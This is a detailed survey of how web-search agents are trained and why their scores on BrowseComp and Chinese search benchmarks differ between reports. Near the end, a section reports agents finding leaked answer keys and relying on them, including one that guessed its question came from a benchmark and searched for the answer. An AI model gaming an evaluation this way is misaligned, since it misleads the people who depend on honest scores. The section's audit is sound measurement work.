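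Developers also screen questions for difficulty. DeepSeek has several versions of its model propose answers, and keeps a question only if a checking agent confirms the reference answer and finds all the proposed ones wrong. Pang and colleagues, who trained the Glasseeker agents, have a search agent attempt each finished question. If the agent succeeds in only a few turns, another model weakens the clues that gave the answer away and the checks start again. MiroMind uses the easier questions early in training and later adds those that stronger agents fail to solve.

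No published ablations of these steps seem to exist, so it is unclear how much the loops, the blurring or the difficulty filters contribute. The nearest evidence is an informal test by Li and colleagues, who trained a model directly on the BrowseComp test questions. It did substantially worse than a model trained on their synthetic questions, although they give no figures. They suspect that the human-written questions are too few and too inconsistent to learn from. Because the small number of questions may explain part of the gap, the result doesn't show that a machine-written question is better than a human-written one.

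### From imitation to reinforcement learning

The first stage of training for search is usually imitation, also known as supervised fine-tuning. Existing models search for answers to the synthetic questions, the developers keep the searches that succeeded, and the new model learns to predict each piece of reasoning and each tool call in them. The recorded search results are included in the training text, so the new model runs no searches of its own at this stage. Its quality therefore depends partly on the models that produced the searches. For MiroThinker 1.0, these were OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3.1 and other models.

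Tongyi DeepResearch and MiroThinker-1.7 go through an extra stage before imitation, called agentic mid-training, in which the model learns from a large volume of text about planning, reasoning and using tools. For MiroThinker-1.7, MiroMind took single steps from successful searches and rewrote them to a higher standard. Neither team measured the effect of this stage alone. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) measured it for a small general model, whose performance on agent tasks improved by more than 6% over 340 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mid-training. That experiment did not use the Chinese search sets.

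MiroMind follows imitation with preference training. It pairs a search that ended in the right answer with one for the same question that ended in a wrong answer, and trains the model to favour the first. If *Δ* is the log-probability of the right search minus that of the wrong one, the main part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

−log *σ*(*β*(*Δ*<sub>model</sub> − *Δ*<sub>reference</sub>)).

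The reference is a copy of the model from before this stage, *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from the copy. At first the two values of *Δ* are equal, so the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the model favours the right search more strongly than the copy does. MiroMind judges searches only by their answers and sets no preferred length or number of steps, because it found that rules of that kind introduced biases. Neither of its reports includes an ablation of this stage.

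In reinforcement learning, the last main stage, the model runs its own searches. It attempts each question several times, and a judge decides which answers are correct. The Tongyi team gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while MiroMind also subtracts a penalty for replies in the wrong format. Both teams, like Li and colleagues, use versions of a method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

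*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = *R*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean(*R*),

where *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the reward for attempt *i* and *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is its advantage. Suppose two attempts out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones have −0.25. Training makes the steps in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. Since the reward depends only on the answer, a pointless search on the way to a correct answer gets the same credit as a useful one.

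If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The Tongyi team therefore starts with questions the model solves only some of the time, and replaces those that become too easy during training. It also leaves out some failed searches, such as those that ran out of space before giving an answer, because including all failures made training unstable.

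Running thousands of searches on the live web is slow and expensive, and a broken search service can make a good search look bad. Both the Tongyi team and Li and colleagues first test their methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia, then train on the live web.

The table shows scores from two projects that measured their agents before and after reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Test | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
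|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-V2 (30B) | BrowseComp-ZH | – | 28.3% | 44.1% |
| | BrowseComp | – | 24.4% | 35.3% |
| | DS-2505 | – | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Glasseeker-9B | BrowseComp-ZH | 32.1% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| | BrowseComp | 18.3% | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| | DS-2510 | 36.0% | 44.0% | 50.0% |

The stage that mattered more differed between the two projects. Reinforcement learning added almost 16 points to WebSailor-V2's score on BrowseComp-ZH, but fewer than five to Glasseeker-9B's. Imitation added 27 points to Glasseeker's score. Its example searches may have been so good that they left less for reinforcement learning to improve, but no experiment tests this. Glasseeker's gain from reinforcement learning could be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 289 questions, although the model also improved on the other four tests in the same ablation.

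Reinforcement learning may also help in different ways on hard and easy questions. Li and colleagues found that pass@1 and pass@3 both rose on the two BrowseComp sets, which suggests that the agent learned to solve questions it had previously failed in all three attempts. On DS-2505, pass@1 rose clearly but pass@3 hardly changed, so the agent mostly became more reliable on questions it could already solve some of the time.

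DeepSeek reports steady gains from spending more on reinforcement learning. Its budget for this stage exceeded 10% of the cost of V3.2's original training, but that budget covered mathematics, programming and other skills as well as search.

### More room to search

A well-trained agent can still fail because it fills its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The window must hold the question, the agent's reasoning and the pages it has read.

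Li and colleagues found that WebSailor-V2 scored about 16% on the English BrowseComp with a context limit of 32,000 tokens and 35.3% with 128,000. Nearly 90% of its correct answers at the higher limit needed no more than 64,000 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit would give a score of roughly 31%, about double the score at 32,000 and only about four points below the score at 128,000.

The Tongyi team found a similar rise in BrowseComp scores as its agent used more turns and a longer context. It also compared context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and the agent with the largest window earned the highest rewards. This comparison favoured the largest window because the team had used a model with a 64,000-token window to choose the training questions, some of which needed long searches. The agent with the smallest window gradually learned to give shorter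 responses.

Developers can also remove text from the context window instead of enlarging it. MiroMind keeps only the five latest tool results, so an agent at turn 50 can read the results from turns 45 to 49, along with its earlier reasoning and tool calls. *MiroThinker* reports that this rule let version 1.0 make up to 600 tool calls within 256,000 tokens.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the clearest measurement of context management because it uses the same model throughout. The model's context window holds 128,000 tokens, and at least a fifth of its searches on BrowseComp exceeded that. Without context management it scored 51.4%. DeepSeek tested several rules that took effect when the window was 80% full. Summarising the search so far and restarting from the summary raised the score to as much as 60.2%, with an average of 364 steps. Discarding all earlier tool calls and results instead raised it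 to 67.6%.

Surprisingly, deleting the record worked better than summarising it, possibly because a summary preserves wrong leads. MiroMind similarly says it restarts with only the question so that a bad search doesn't influence the next one.

Other developers have adopted the method with different settings. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, applies it to both BrowseComp sets with a maximum of 1,000 steps. The agent discards everything once the record reaches 72,000 tokens in English, but only 41,000 in Chinese. On a sample of 200 English questions, StepFun also compared this approach with summarizing the record, keeping only its first and latest parts, and using several agents. The several-agent version scored 68.5% and took 721 steps. StepFun concludes that these methods improve accuracy by using more steps. In November, *Jais 3* (2026), the report on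 an Arabic-centred model, still used DeepSeek's discard rule for BrowseComp, with a threshold of 95,000 tokens.

MiroThinker-1.7 is limited to 300 turns per attempt on both the English BrowseComp and the Chinese set, and to 200 on DS-2510. It must answer on the last of its five restarts, using the best answer it found earlier if necessary. Restarts can account for much of the work on hard questions. On 295 BrowseComp questions that it often failed, it averaged 1,185 steps, the equivalent of almost four full attempts.

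### Does searching longer make an agent better?

MiroMind argues in its first report that longer searches raise scores. After reinforcement learning, the 30-billion-parameter version of MiroThinker 1.0 ran much longer searches than it had after imitation training, and its scores rose by an average of 8 to 10 points across four tests, including BrowseComp-ZH. MiroMind calls this "interactive scaling" and compares it to making a model larger.

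Training may have made the agent search better as well as longer, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from longer searches. MiroMind also found that some of the additional tool calls were redundant.

The next generation of MiroThinker, however, did better with shorter searches. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* reports that MiroThinker-1.7-mini performed 16.7% better across five tests than MiroThinker-1.5, with about 43% fewer turns. Both agents have 30 billion parameters. MiroMind credits the mid-training stage, although it did not test the new agent without that stage. In the test of three agents described earlier, PrimeSeeker, another 30-billion-parameter agent, solved more of DS-2510 than MiroThinker did, with fewer than half as many tool calls per success.

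DeepSeek's experiment is better evidence that longer searches themselves can help, since the model stayed the same and only the rules for long searches changed. The two findings are compatible because a good agent needs fewer steps for most questions but still benefits from being able to continue when a search would otherwise stop without an answer.

Even DeepSeek's result comes partly from extra attempts. An agent that discards its search record and continues is nearly starting again, except that it does so when its context window is full rather than after a wrong answer. DeepSeek also tried several separate searches, taking the answer from the one with the fewest steps. This did about as well as discarding the record but used many more steps in total.

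### Checking answers

MiroThinker-H1 adds a local and a global verifier to MiroThinker-1.7. A language model tends to follow the most probable line of reasoning, which on a hard question may mean repeatedly confirming its first idea. During the search, the local verifier prompts it to explore other possibilities and test them against what it finds on the web. At the end, the global verifier collects the evidence for the answer and, if there isn't enough, has the agent fill the gaps or search again. It then chooses the answer with the most complete and reliable support.

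Like the questions, the global verifier relies on answers being easier to check than to find. In the cavalry example, an agent with a candidate regiment could look up whether it changed places with the 1st Cavalry. If the agent had picked the wrong officer at the start, the dates of the coin and the war would probably not fit.

| | MiroThinker-1.7 | MiroThinker-H1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 74.0% | 88.2% | 14.2 |
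| BrowseComp-ZH | 75.3% | 84.4% | 9.1 |
| DS-2510 | 62.0% | 72.0% | 10.0 |

The gain of about 26 questions on BrowseComp-ZH is too large to be due to chance. The gain on DS-2510 is probably real too, because both scores are averages over eight runs.

H1 uses far more computing power. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* gives its default budget for all benchmarks as "16× compute". H1 scored 85.9% on BrowseComp at that budget and 88.2% at 64×, a gain of 2.3 points for four times the computing power. The main results list 88.2%, so that score apparently comes from the larger budget, despite the stated default. The scores on the two Chinese sets probably come from the 16× budget, but MiroMind doesn't give a separate budget for them.

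MiroMind tested the local verifier alone on the 295 hard BrowseComp questions. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 58.5%, while the average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211. The fall in steps is good evidence that the verifier does more than allow extra attempts. The size of the gain is less certain because MiroMind chose these questions for how often MiroThinker-1.7 failed them, and some failures would have been bad luck. If the 32.1% comes from the same runs used to choose the questions, the old agent would probably do better on a fresh run without any verifier.

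Fewer steps don't necessarily mean less computing, since a single step can contain a lot of reasoning. This may be how H1 can take fewer steps on hard questions and still have a budget many times larger.

### Could extra attempts explain the gain?

Running an agent several times and combining the answers can produce gains of this size. In Tongyi DeepResearch's "Heavy Mode", several copies research the same question independently and another model writes a final answer from their reports. According to *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, this raised the agent's BrowseComp-ZH score from 46.7% to 58.1%, a gain of 11.4 points compared with H1's 9.1.

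The comparison somewhat understates H1's improvement, because H1 started from a much higher score. Heavy Mode removed about a fifth of Tongyi's errors, while H1 removed more than a third of MiroThinker-1.7's. But the Tongyi team doesn't state how many copies it used, so the two methods may have used very different amounts of compute.

Even a crude way of choosing among answers can help. DeepSeek ran several searches in parallel and took the answer from the one with the fewest steps, regardless of the evidence. This scored close to 67.6%, about 16 points above a single search without context management, perhaps because a short search is more likely to have found a clear answer.

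A good checker could also raise scores substantially by choosing among several attempts. Tongyi answers 63.7% of BrowseComp-ZH questions correctly at least once in three attempts (pass@3), which is 17 points above its average for one attempt. A checker that always recognised the correct answer would gain all 17 points, while one that chose at random would gain nothing. The gain from H1's global verifier could therefore come from the extra searches, from good choices among them, or from both.

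To separate these explanations, MiroMind would have to give MiroThinker-1.7 the same computing budget as H1, let it make as many attempts as the budget allowed, and choose the most common answer. Its report contains no such test. For BrowseComp-ZH and DS-2510, the report also gives results only with both verifiers or with neither, not with each one separately. Extra attempts are unlikely to explain everything, given the drop in steps on the hard questions, but they could account for much of the gain on the Chinese sets.

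### Small agents trained for long searches

The Glasseeker ablations show that a mismatch between training and context management can cause problems. Glasseeker-9B, the version that scored 64.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, summarises its search when the record becomes too long, a step Pang and colleagues call compaction. Compaction complicates reinforcement learning because it divides one search into several pieces, each with different text in the context window.

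Suppose a search is split into one piece of 9,000 tokens and another of 1,000. If the training method averages over each piece separately and adds the results, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as each token in the long one. Searches with more pieces also count for more in total. Pang and colleagues correct this by multiplying each piece's advantage by its share of the search's tokens, here 0.9 and 0.1, so that all 10,000 tokens have equal weight.

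| Training of Glasseeker-9B | BrowseComp-ZH | DS-2510 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 59.5% | 44.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 51.2% | 47.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with compaction | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| Compaction and corrected method | 64.0% | 50.0% |

On BrowseComp-ZH, the agent scored about eight points lower after reinforcement learning without compaction than after imitation training alone. Pang and colleagues attribute the drop to searches that outgrew the context window during training and testing. The full method scored almost 13 points higher than the version without compaction, more than chance would explain. On DS-2510, the differences between the four versions are too small to rank them.

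Changes to reinforcement learning moved Glasseeker's score between 51.2% and 64.0%, while its questions and imitation training stayed the same. This qualifies the finding by both the Tongyi team and Li and colleagues that good data and a stable training environment matter more than the choice of algorithm. The algorithm may matter more when the agent has to learn from searches that don't fit into one context window.

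Glasseeker-4B scored 21 points below Glasseeker-9B on BrowseComp-ZH, although the gap was only about 13 points on the English BrowseComp. Size is not a firm limit, though, because Apodex-1.0-4B-SFT, which is no bigger than Glasseeker-4B, scored within a point of Glasseeker-9B on BrowseComp-ZH. Its name suggests that it had only imitation training (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). The Apodex and Glasseeker scores come from different harnesses, so they don't show that Apodex's training is better.

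*LexiHorizon* (2026) also addresses training for long searches. It combines a larger context budget with a window that preserves the agent's reasoning, and adds an outcome-dependent reward for search effort. Its ablations indicate that enlarging the window and better managing the text in it have complementary benefits.

*QREF* (2026) adds a module between the agent and the search engine that refines the agent's queries and filters the evidence that comes back. The experiments add this module to two existing agents, WebSailor-32B and Tongyi DeepResearch, and include BrowseComp-ZH among four tests. Using two agents with different training is useful because a gain on both would be less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

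FALCA-4B scored 13 points higher than its starting model on DS-2510. This difference combines the effects of training and answer checking, because a second copy of the model looks for evidence against its answers.

### What the ablations leave unexplained

The largest difference is in the starting models, which improved a great deal between 2025 and 2026. In Pang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B scored 32.1% on BrowseComp-ZH before they trained it. WebSailor-V2, which has more than three times as many parameters, scored slightly lower after imitation training a year earlier. Qwen3.6-27B scored 52.1% without further training, more than Tongyi DeepResearch did after its full search training. The tests used different harnesses, but a newer general model could evidently match an older one trained for search.

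The difference between a starting model and a trained agent is also less clear now that developers train general models to search, as DeepSeek did with 50,275 search tasks. When a small team starts from a recent model, the model's developer may already have trained it to search.

MiroThinker 1.0 gives a rough idea of how much the starting model matters, because all three versions went through the same stages of training. *MiroThinker* reports BrowseComp-ZH scores of 40.2% for the 8-billion-parameter version, 47.8% for 30 billion and 55.6% for 72 billion. The choice of starting model therefore made a difference of 15 points, more than the average gain from reinforcement learning. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because MiroMind used models from two generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

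Glasseeker-9B, from October 2026, scored 24 points higher than the similarly sized 8-billion-parameter version of MiroThinker 1.0, from November 2025. The newer agent had a better starting model and used different questions, example searches and a different harness. Dividing the 24 points among these causes would require training the old and new starting models with both the old and the new methods, then testing all four agents with the same tools. None of these projects did this.

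The gains from separate papers also can't be added together, because one improvement can reduce the benefit of another. Context management helps most when an agent often fills its context window, so it would help less with a larger window or more efficient searching. Similarly, checking extra attempts adds little if the agent already gives the same correct answer every time.

Most of the cleanest measurements come from the English BrowseComp, including DeepSeek's comparison of context rules, WebSailor-V2's context curve and the test of H1's local verifier. BrowseComp-ZH has before-and-after scores for reinforcement learning, Heavy Mode and H1, and DS-2510 has fewer. Chinese pages may fill the context window at a different rate from English ones. StepFun's lower threshold for Chinese suggests that the best settings differ, but StepFun doesn't explain how it chose its settings.

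## Why one model gets different scores in different reports

DeepSeek-V3.2 has scores of 65.0% and 53.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, and GPT-5 has scores of 75.0% and 66.0% on DS-2510. *LightThinker++* (2026) reports the lower score in each pair. The paper is about training a small agent to manage its search record, and it lists larger models for comparison.

| Model | Benchmark | *LightThinker++* | Other reports |
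|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | BrowseComp-ZH | 53.6% | 65.0% |
| | DS-2510 | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| | BrowseComp | 35.0% | 51.4% without context management, 67.6% with it |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-ZH | 61.3% | 63.0% and 65.0% |
| | DS-2510 | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| | BrowseComp | 61.5% | 54.9% |

GPT-5's differences on the two Chinese sets are small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap of 11 points on BrowseComp-ZH is not.

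*LightThinker++* used ordinary tools: Google search with ten results per query, the Jina page reader, and a small Qwen model that picks out relevant passages. GPT-5 judged the answers. A weak setup should have lowered every model's score, but GPT-5 did better than usual on the English BrowseComp, and DeepSeek-V3.1 got 49.5% on BrowseComp-ZH, almost the same as the 49.2% that Peng and colleagues list for it. The cause is therefore probably something specific to V3.2.

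A lack of context management can't fully explain the lower score, because V3.2 scored 51.4% on BrowseComp without it and only 35.0% here. A more likely cause is that the model ran with its thinking mode off. *LightThinker++* used V3.2 in that mode to generate training examples, and its results table doesn't specify the mode. If the test also ran with thinking off, the 65.0% and the 53.6% are scores for two variants of the model.

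### Names, editions and copied scores

Some scores seem to conflict only because the model's version or settings are left out. On DS-2505, Peng and colleagues give 71.0% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 78.0% for V3.2, which can look like two results for one model if the version is missing. GPT-5's scores also depend on its reasoning effort and whether it works alone. Wizwand's *Deep Search on BrowseComp-ZH* lists 63.0% with high effort and 56.5% for a single agent with medium effort. Several medium-effort agents working together got 62.9%.

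Leaving out the edition can cause a larger error. Wizwand's *Search Agent Evaluation on XBench* gives 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 77% for GPT-5 without naming the edition. The scores match those for DS-2505. A reader who took them for DS-2510 results would overestimate DeepSeek-V3.2's score by about 22 points.

Copying can also attach a score to the wrong model. Dou and colleagues' table lists 53.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on DS-2510, but an earlier collection lists that score for Gemini 3 Pro and has no score for 3.1 Pro. Pang and colleagues list 71.6%, taken from another report, for Gemini 3 Pro on the same edition. The difference of almost 19 points is too large to be chance, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which is right.

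SearchArt probably copied its 75.3% for GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp-ZH correctly from *LiveBrowseComp* but wrongly labelled it as official. *LiveBrowseComp* reported the same figure two months earlier, and the two papers also give the same scores for Kimi K2.5 (62.3%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (74.8%).

*LiveBrowseComp* reports testing all 11 models in one harness without context management. But its scores for DeepSeek-V3.2, 51.4% on BrowseComp and 65.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, match those DeepSeek published, and its 77.3% for Seed 2.0 on BrowseComp matches ByteDance's. Three matches to the decimal are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the team may have copied some of its scores for the older benchmarks.

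### Room to search, and permission to start again

Limits on the length of a search can change a score more than most differences between models. *LexiHorizon* compares two versions of a 9-billion-parameter agent, one trained and tested with a context limit of 128,000 tokens and the other with 64,000. On BrowseComp-ZH, the first scored 38.5% and the second 12.8%. Across the tests, the share of runs that ended with a valid answer fell from 99.9% to 67.0% with the lower limit. The gap combines the effects of worse training and less room during the test.

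Restarts raise scores too. Pang and colleagues let their agent start again if it used up its turns without answering, for a maximum of five attempts. On the English BrowseComp, Glasseeker-9B scored 54.5% on first attempts and 61.6% with restarts. They also work out how much such a rule adds. If *p* is the chance that one attempt solves a question, and *e* is the chance that it runs out of turns without an answer, then the score with up to *K* attempts is

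*p*(1 + *e* + *e*² + … + *e*<sup>*K*−1</sup>) = *p*(1 − *e*<sup>*K*</sup>) / (1 − *e*).

With *p* = 0.4, *e* = 0.2 and six attempts, the score rises from 40% to 50%, although the agent is no better at any single attempt. If all questions were equally hard, Glasseeker's gain would mean that about 12% of attempts ran out of turns. The true share is probably higher, because the agent is more likely to run out of turns on questions it would also fail on the next attempt.

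Under this rule, an agent that often runs out of turns gets more attempts than one that quickly gives a wrong answer. Pang and colleagues therefore propose a total turn budget that a restart does not reset. Their main results still include restarts, but they also publish the first-attempt score for BrowseComp.

### An agent in somebody else's harness

Scores conflict most when one team tests another team's agent. *LexiHorizon* compares four models using the same tools, search engine, interaction budget and judge, and averages eight runs per question. Three of the models have BrowseComp-ZH scores elsewhere.

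| Model | Score elsewhere | *LexiHorizon* |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 72.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% | 36.4% |

The same change of harness caused both the 40-point gap between the first two scores for MiroThinker-1.7-mini and the small gap for Qwen3.5-9B. In *LexiHorizon*, 16.8% of MiroThinker's tool calls failed and only 59.9% of its runs produced a valid answer. MiroThinker's own harness repairs malformed tool calls before running them and restarts searches that end without an answer, so the agent was running without support it normally has.

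Missing answers explain only part of the gap. If MiroThinker had answered every question with the same accuracy as the ones it did answer, it would have scored about 53%. This assumes that its rate of valid answers on BrowseComp-ZH was the same as its rate across all the team's tests, which is the only rate the team gives. Qwen3.5-27B's low score is harder to explain, because 98% of its runs produced a valid answer and only 4% of its tool calls failed, yet it scored half of what SearchArt reports.

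*LexiHorizon* concludes that its own agent, at 38.5%, outperforms MiroThinker-1.7-mini. That is true in this harness, but a user who ran each agent with its developer's software might see a different order.

### Does a shared harness change the order?

The ranking of three models changed when *LexiHorizon* ran them in a shared harness. Scores reported elsewhere put MiroThinker-1.7-mini ten points above Qwen3.5-27B and 40 above Qwen3.5-9B. In the shared harness, Qwen3.5-9B came first and the other two were level.

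A ranking also reversed when Peng and colleagues gave three agents a shared budget of 300 tool calls. On DS-2510, MiroThinker ordinarily scores 57.2% and PrimeSeeker 41.0%, but with the shared budget PrimeSeeker led by 68% to 58%. The main reason is that the test let agents retry after a wrong answer. PrimeSeeker makes few calls per attempt, so it could retry more often within the budget, and its solve rate is close to its pass@3 of 64.0%. The reversal therefore shows that PrimeSeeker reaches a correct answer with fewer calls, not that its first answer is more reliable.

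Pang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B in the same harness. The models scored 85.4%, 69.6% and 52.1% respectively on BrowseComp-ZH. On DS-2510, GLM-5.2 led DeepSeek 72.0% to 68.0%, a difference of four questions out of 100 that could easily be chance. Qwen came last on both sets by a clear margin. So this harness ranks models consistently when they are far apart.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also appears in *LiveBrowseComp*, where it scored 74.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, 11 points below the record score that Pang and colleagues measured. On the LiveBrowseComp questions, it scored 38.3% in *LiveBrowseComp* and about ten points higher, 48.1%, in Pang and colleagues' test.

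Both tests used Serper, which supplies Google results, and read pages through Jina, which narrows down the possible causes. But *LiveBrowseComp* stopped each run at 250 steps or 256,000 tokens and used no context management. Pang and colleagues, testing several months later, summarised long searches, allowed restarts and gave the model additional tools, including one for delegating work to copies of itself. The most likely cause is the difference in how long the model could search, although neither team changed one setting at a time.

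The record on BrowseComp-ZH, already held by only one point, is therefore even less secure. In the *LiveBrowseComp* table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks sixth of 11 models on BrowseComp-ZH, behind Seed 2.0 at 79.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 78.2% and three others within a point of its own score. GLM-5.1 is only one point behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro in that table, while the newer GLM-5.2 trails it by 16 points in Pang and colleagues' harness.

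### Changing only the retriever

Two agents that use different search engines receive different pages, so part of the gap between their scores may come from the engines. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) removes this difference by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents. It uses a subset of the questions in the English BrowseComp. For each question, the collection includes documents that people have checked and found to support the answer, and others that look relevant but don't help. An agent searches the collection through a retriever, the program that decides which documents match a query.

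*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), which also uses the collection, describes two common retrievers. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares texts as lists of numbers, so it can match a query to a passage that expresses the same idea in different words. *BrowseComp-Plus* paired several retrievers with both open and closed models and found that better retrieval raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches. Accuracy rose further when the agents received ideal retrieval results. The same model can therefore score higher with a better search engine.

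*LiveBrowseComp* ran the opposite experiment on the same collection, removing every document that supported an answer and leaving the misleading and irrelevant ones. Six models averaged 26.1% pass@4 from memory alone and 6.2% when they searched the remaining documents. MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

Bad search results can apparently be worse than none, which makes Zhou and colleagues' explanation for DeepSeek's poor launch result more plausible. They suspected that unreliable pages had overridden the model's own knowledge. But the new experiment shares a weakness with the old one. The prompt for the memory test told models to make their best guess, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check evidence and note uncertainty. When searching, some models may have left out a correct guess because they found nothing to support it.

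A fixed collection also helps researchers attribute gains to training, because the documents stay the same between runs. In *CAFE* (2026), successive stages of training raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 4.4% to 7.7% on BrowseComp-Plus. These scores count only exact matches with the reference answer, so they are not comparable with scores from an LLM judge. BrowseComp-Plus is in English, so it doesn't measure how much the choice of retriever matters on the Chinese web.

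### Subsets, judges and a changing web

Some researchers test a model on only part of a benchmark. To save money, Peng and colleagues tested PrimeSeeker on a fixed subset of 200 of the 289 BrowseComp-ZH questions, but they compare its score with those of agents tested on the full set. If the 200 were chosen at random, PrimeSeeker's score of 42.3% could differ from its full-set score by up to about four points. Pang and colleagues found that results on their own 200-question subset of the English BrowseComp differed from full-set results by less than 1%.

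**Products and models.** When BrowseComp-ZH launched, people tested the search products by hand. OpenAI DeepResearch's 42.9% comes from such a test, while nearly all later scores come from automated tests. GPT-5's two scores on DS-2510 may also differ because one is for a product and the other is for a model, if the 75% really belongs to ChatGPT-5-Pro.

**Judges.** *LightThinker++* used GPT-5 to judge answers, *LexiHorizon* used DeepSeek-V4 Flash and *LiveBrowseComp* used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. None of the three had two judges grade the same answers, so the judge's effect on scores for the Chinese sets is unknown, though it is probably a few points at most because the answers are short. Technical rules also affect scores. For example, *LiveBrowseComp* marks an answer wrong if its program fails five times to read the judge's verdict.

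A model's score can depend on when it was tested, because web pages and search rankings change and can make a question easier or harder. A new page may contain the question and its answer. No team seems to have rerun an unchanged agent on the Chinese sets a year later, which would show how much these changes affect scores.

### Agents that find the answer key

xbench encrypts its questions, but encryption stops working once somebody posts a readable copy. For the English BrowseComp, this has happened many times. Pang and colleagues found agents reading reference answers in datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and in the published search logs of other agents. Research papers that discuss individual questions are another source. In one case an agent decided that its question probably came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and found a record with the answer.

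To measure the effect, they flagged searches and page visits that involved benchmark sites, then used a language model to check whether the returned text matched the question. They compared each agent's accuracy before and after blocking this material.

| Agent | Runs with leaks | Accuracy on those runs, before and after blocking | Overall BrowseComp score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |
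| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |

Three of the five agents lost less than a point. Agents-A1 lost five points because it often found leaks and relied on them when it did. Blocking didn't change the agents' ranking, but Apodex-mini's lead over Agents-A1 grew from less than one point to almost six.

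Not every leak changes an answer. The agent that searched for the exact wording had already found the correct dates on other pages. Another agent read a correction to the reference answer on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the judge still marked its reply wrong. The before-and-after comparison accounts for such cases by measuring lost accuracy instead of counting every leak as a false success.

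The audit covers only the English BrowseComp, so the rates for BrowseComp-ZH and xbench-DeepSearch could be higher or lower. Pang and colleagues block known sites and any address or query containing a benchmark's name, but a copy on an unknown site under another name would get through.

Leaks in training data are harder to detect. The usual check looks for long strings of words that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. It finds exact copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can run such a check only on public data. Pang and colleagues have released their training questions, as have Peng and colleagues, so outsiders can check the search training but not all the data used earlier to train the starting models.

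A closed-book test measures how many questions a model can answer from memory, and running it doesn't require access to the training data. Pang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions from memory, while open-weight models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH without any tools. That is a pass@4 score, so it isn't directly comparable to the 29.1% that o1 scored in one attempt when the benchmark launched, but it is still very high for questions written to require searching.

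These results don't prove contamination, because a model trained on many texts about Chinese film can recognise an actor from three clues even if the question wasn't in its training data. Pang and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's result to this kind of broad knowledge, but their test doesn't separate it from memorised answers, since both produce a correct reply without a search.

Closed-book scores also depend on the settings. *LiveBrowseComp* turned off DeepSeek-V4-Pro's thinking mode for the memory test but left it on for several other models, which probably lowered DeepSeek's score. On BrowseComp, DeepSeek solved 20.4% from memory and gained 49.4 points with tools, while MiniMax-M2.5 solved 44.5% from memory and gained 28.5 points. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much more DeepSeek depends on searching.

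### Old questions and fresh ones

*LiveBrowseComp* tries to remove any help from a model's memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the team built the set. The facts come from six regularly updated databases covering news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes, and the team excluded events that had received worldwide attention. Reviewers also discarded any question for which they found older pages that could replace the recent ones.

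Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the averages over four runs were as follows.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | *LiveBrowseComp* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 75.3% | 43.2% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 79.2% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 78.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 74.8% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 74.6% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 65.0% | 37.6% |
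| GLM-5.1 | 68.0% | 73.5% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 74.8% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 62.3% | 30.5% |
| GLM-5 | 59.0% | 68.7% | 28.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 60.4% | 66.1% | 28.0% |

The team describes the drop from BrowseComp as 25 to 40 points, but in its table the drop ranges from 14 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0, with an average of 29. The fresh scores are 27 to 43 points lower than those on BrowseComp-ZH.

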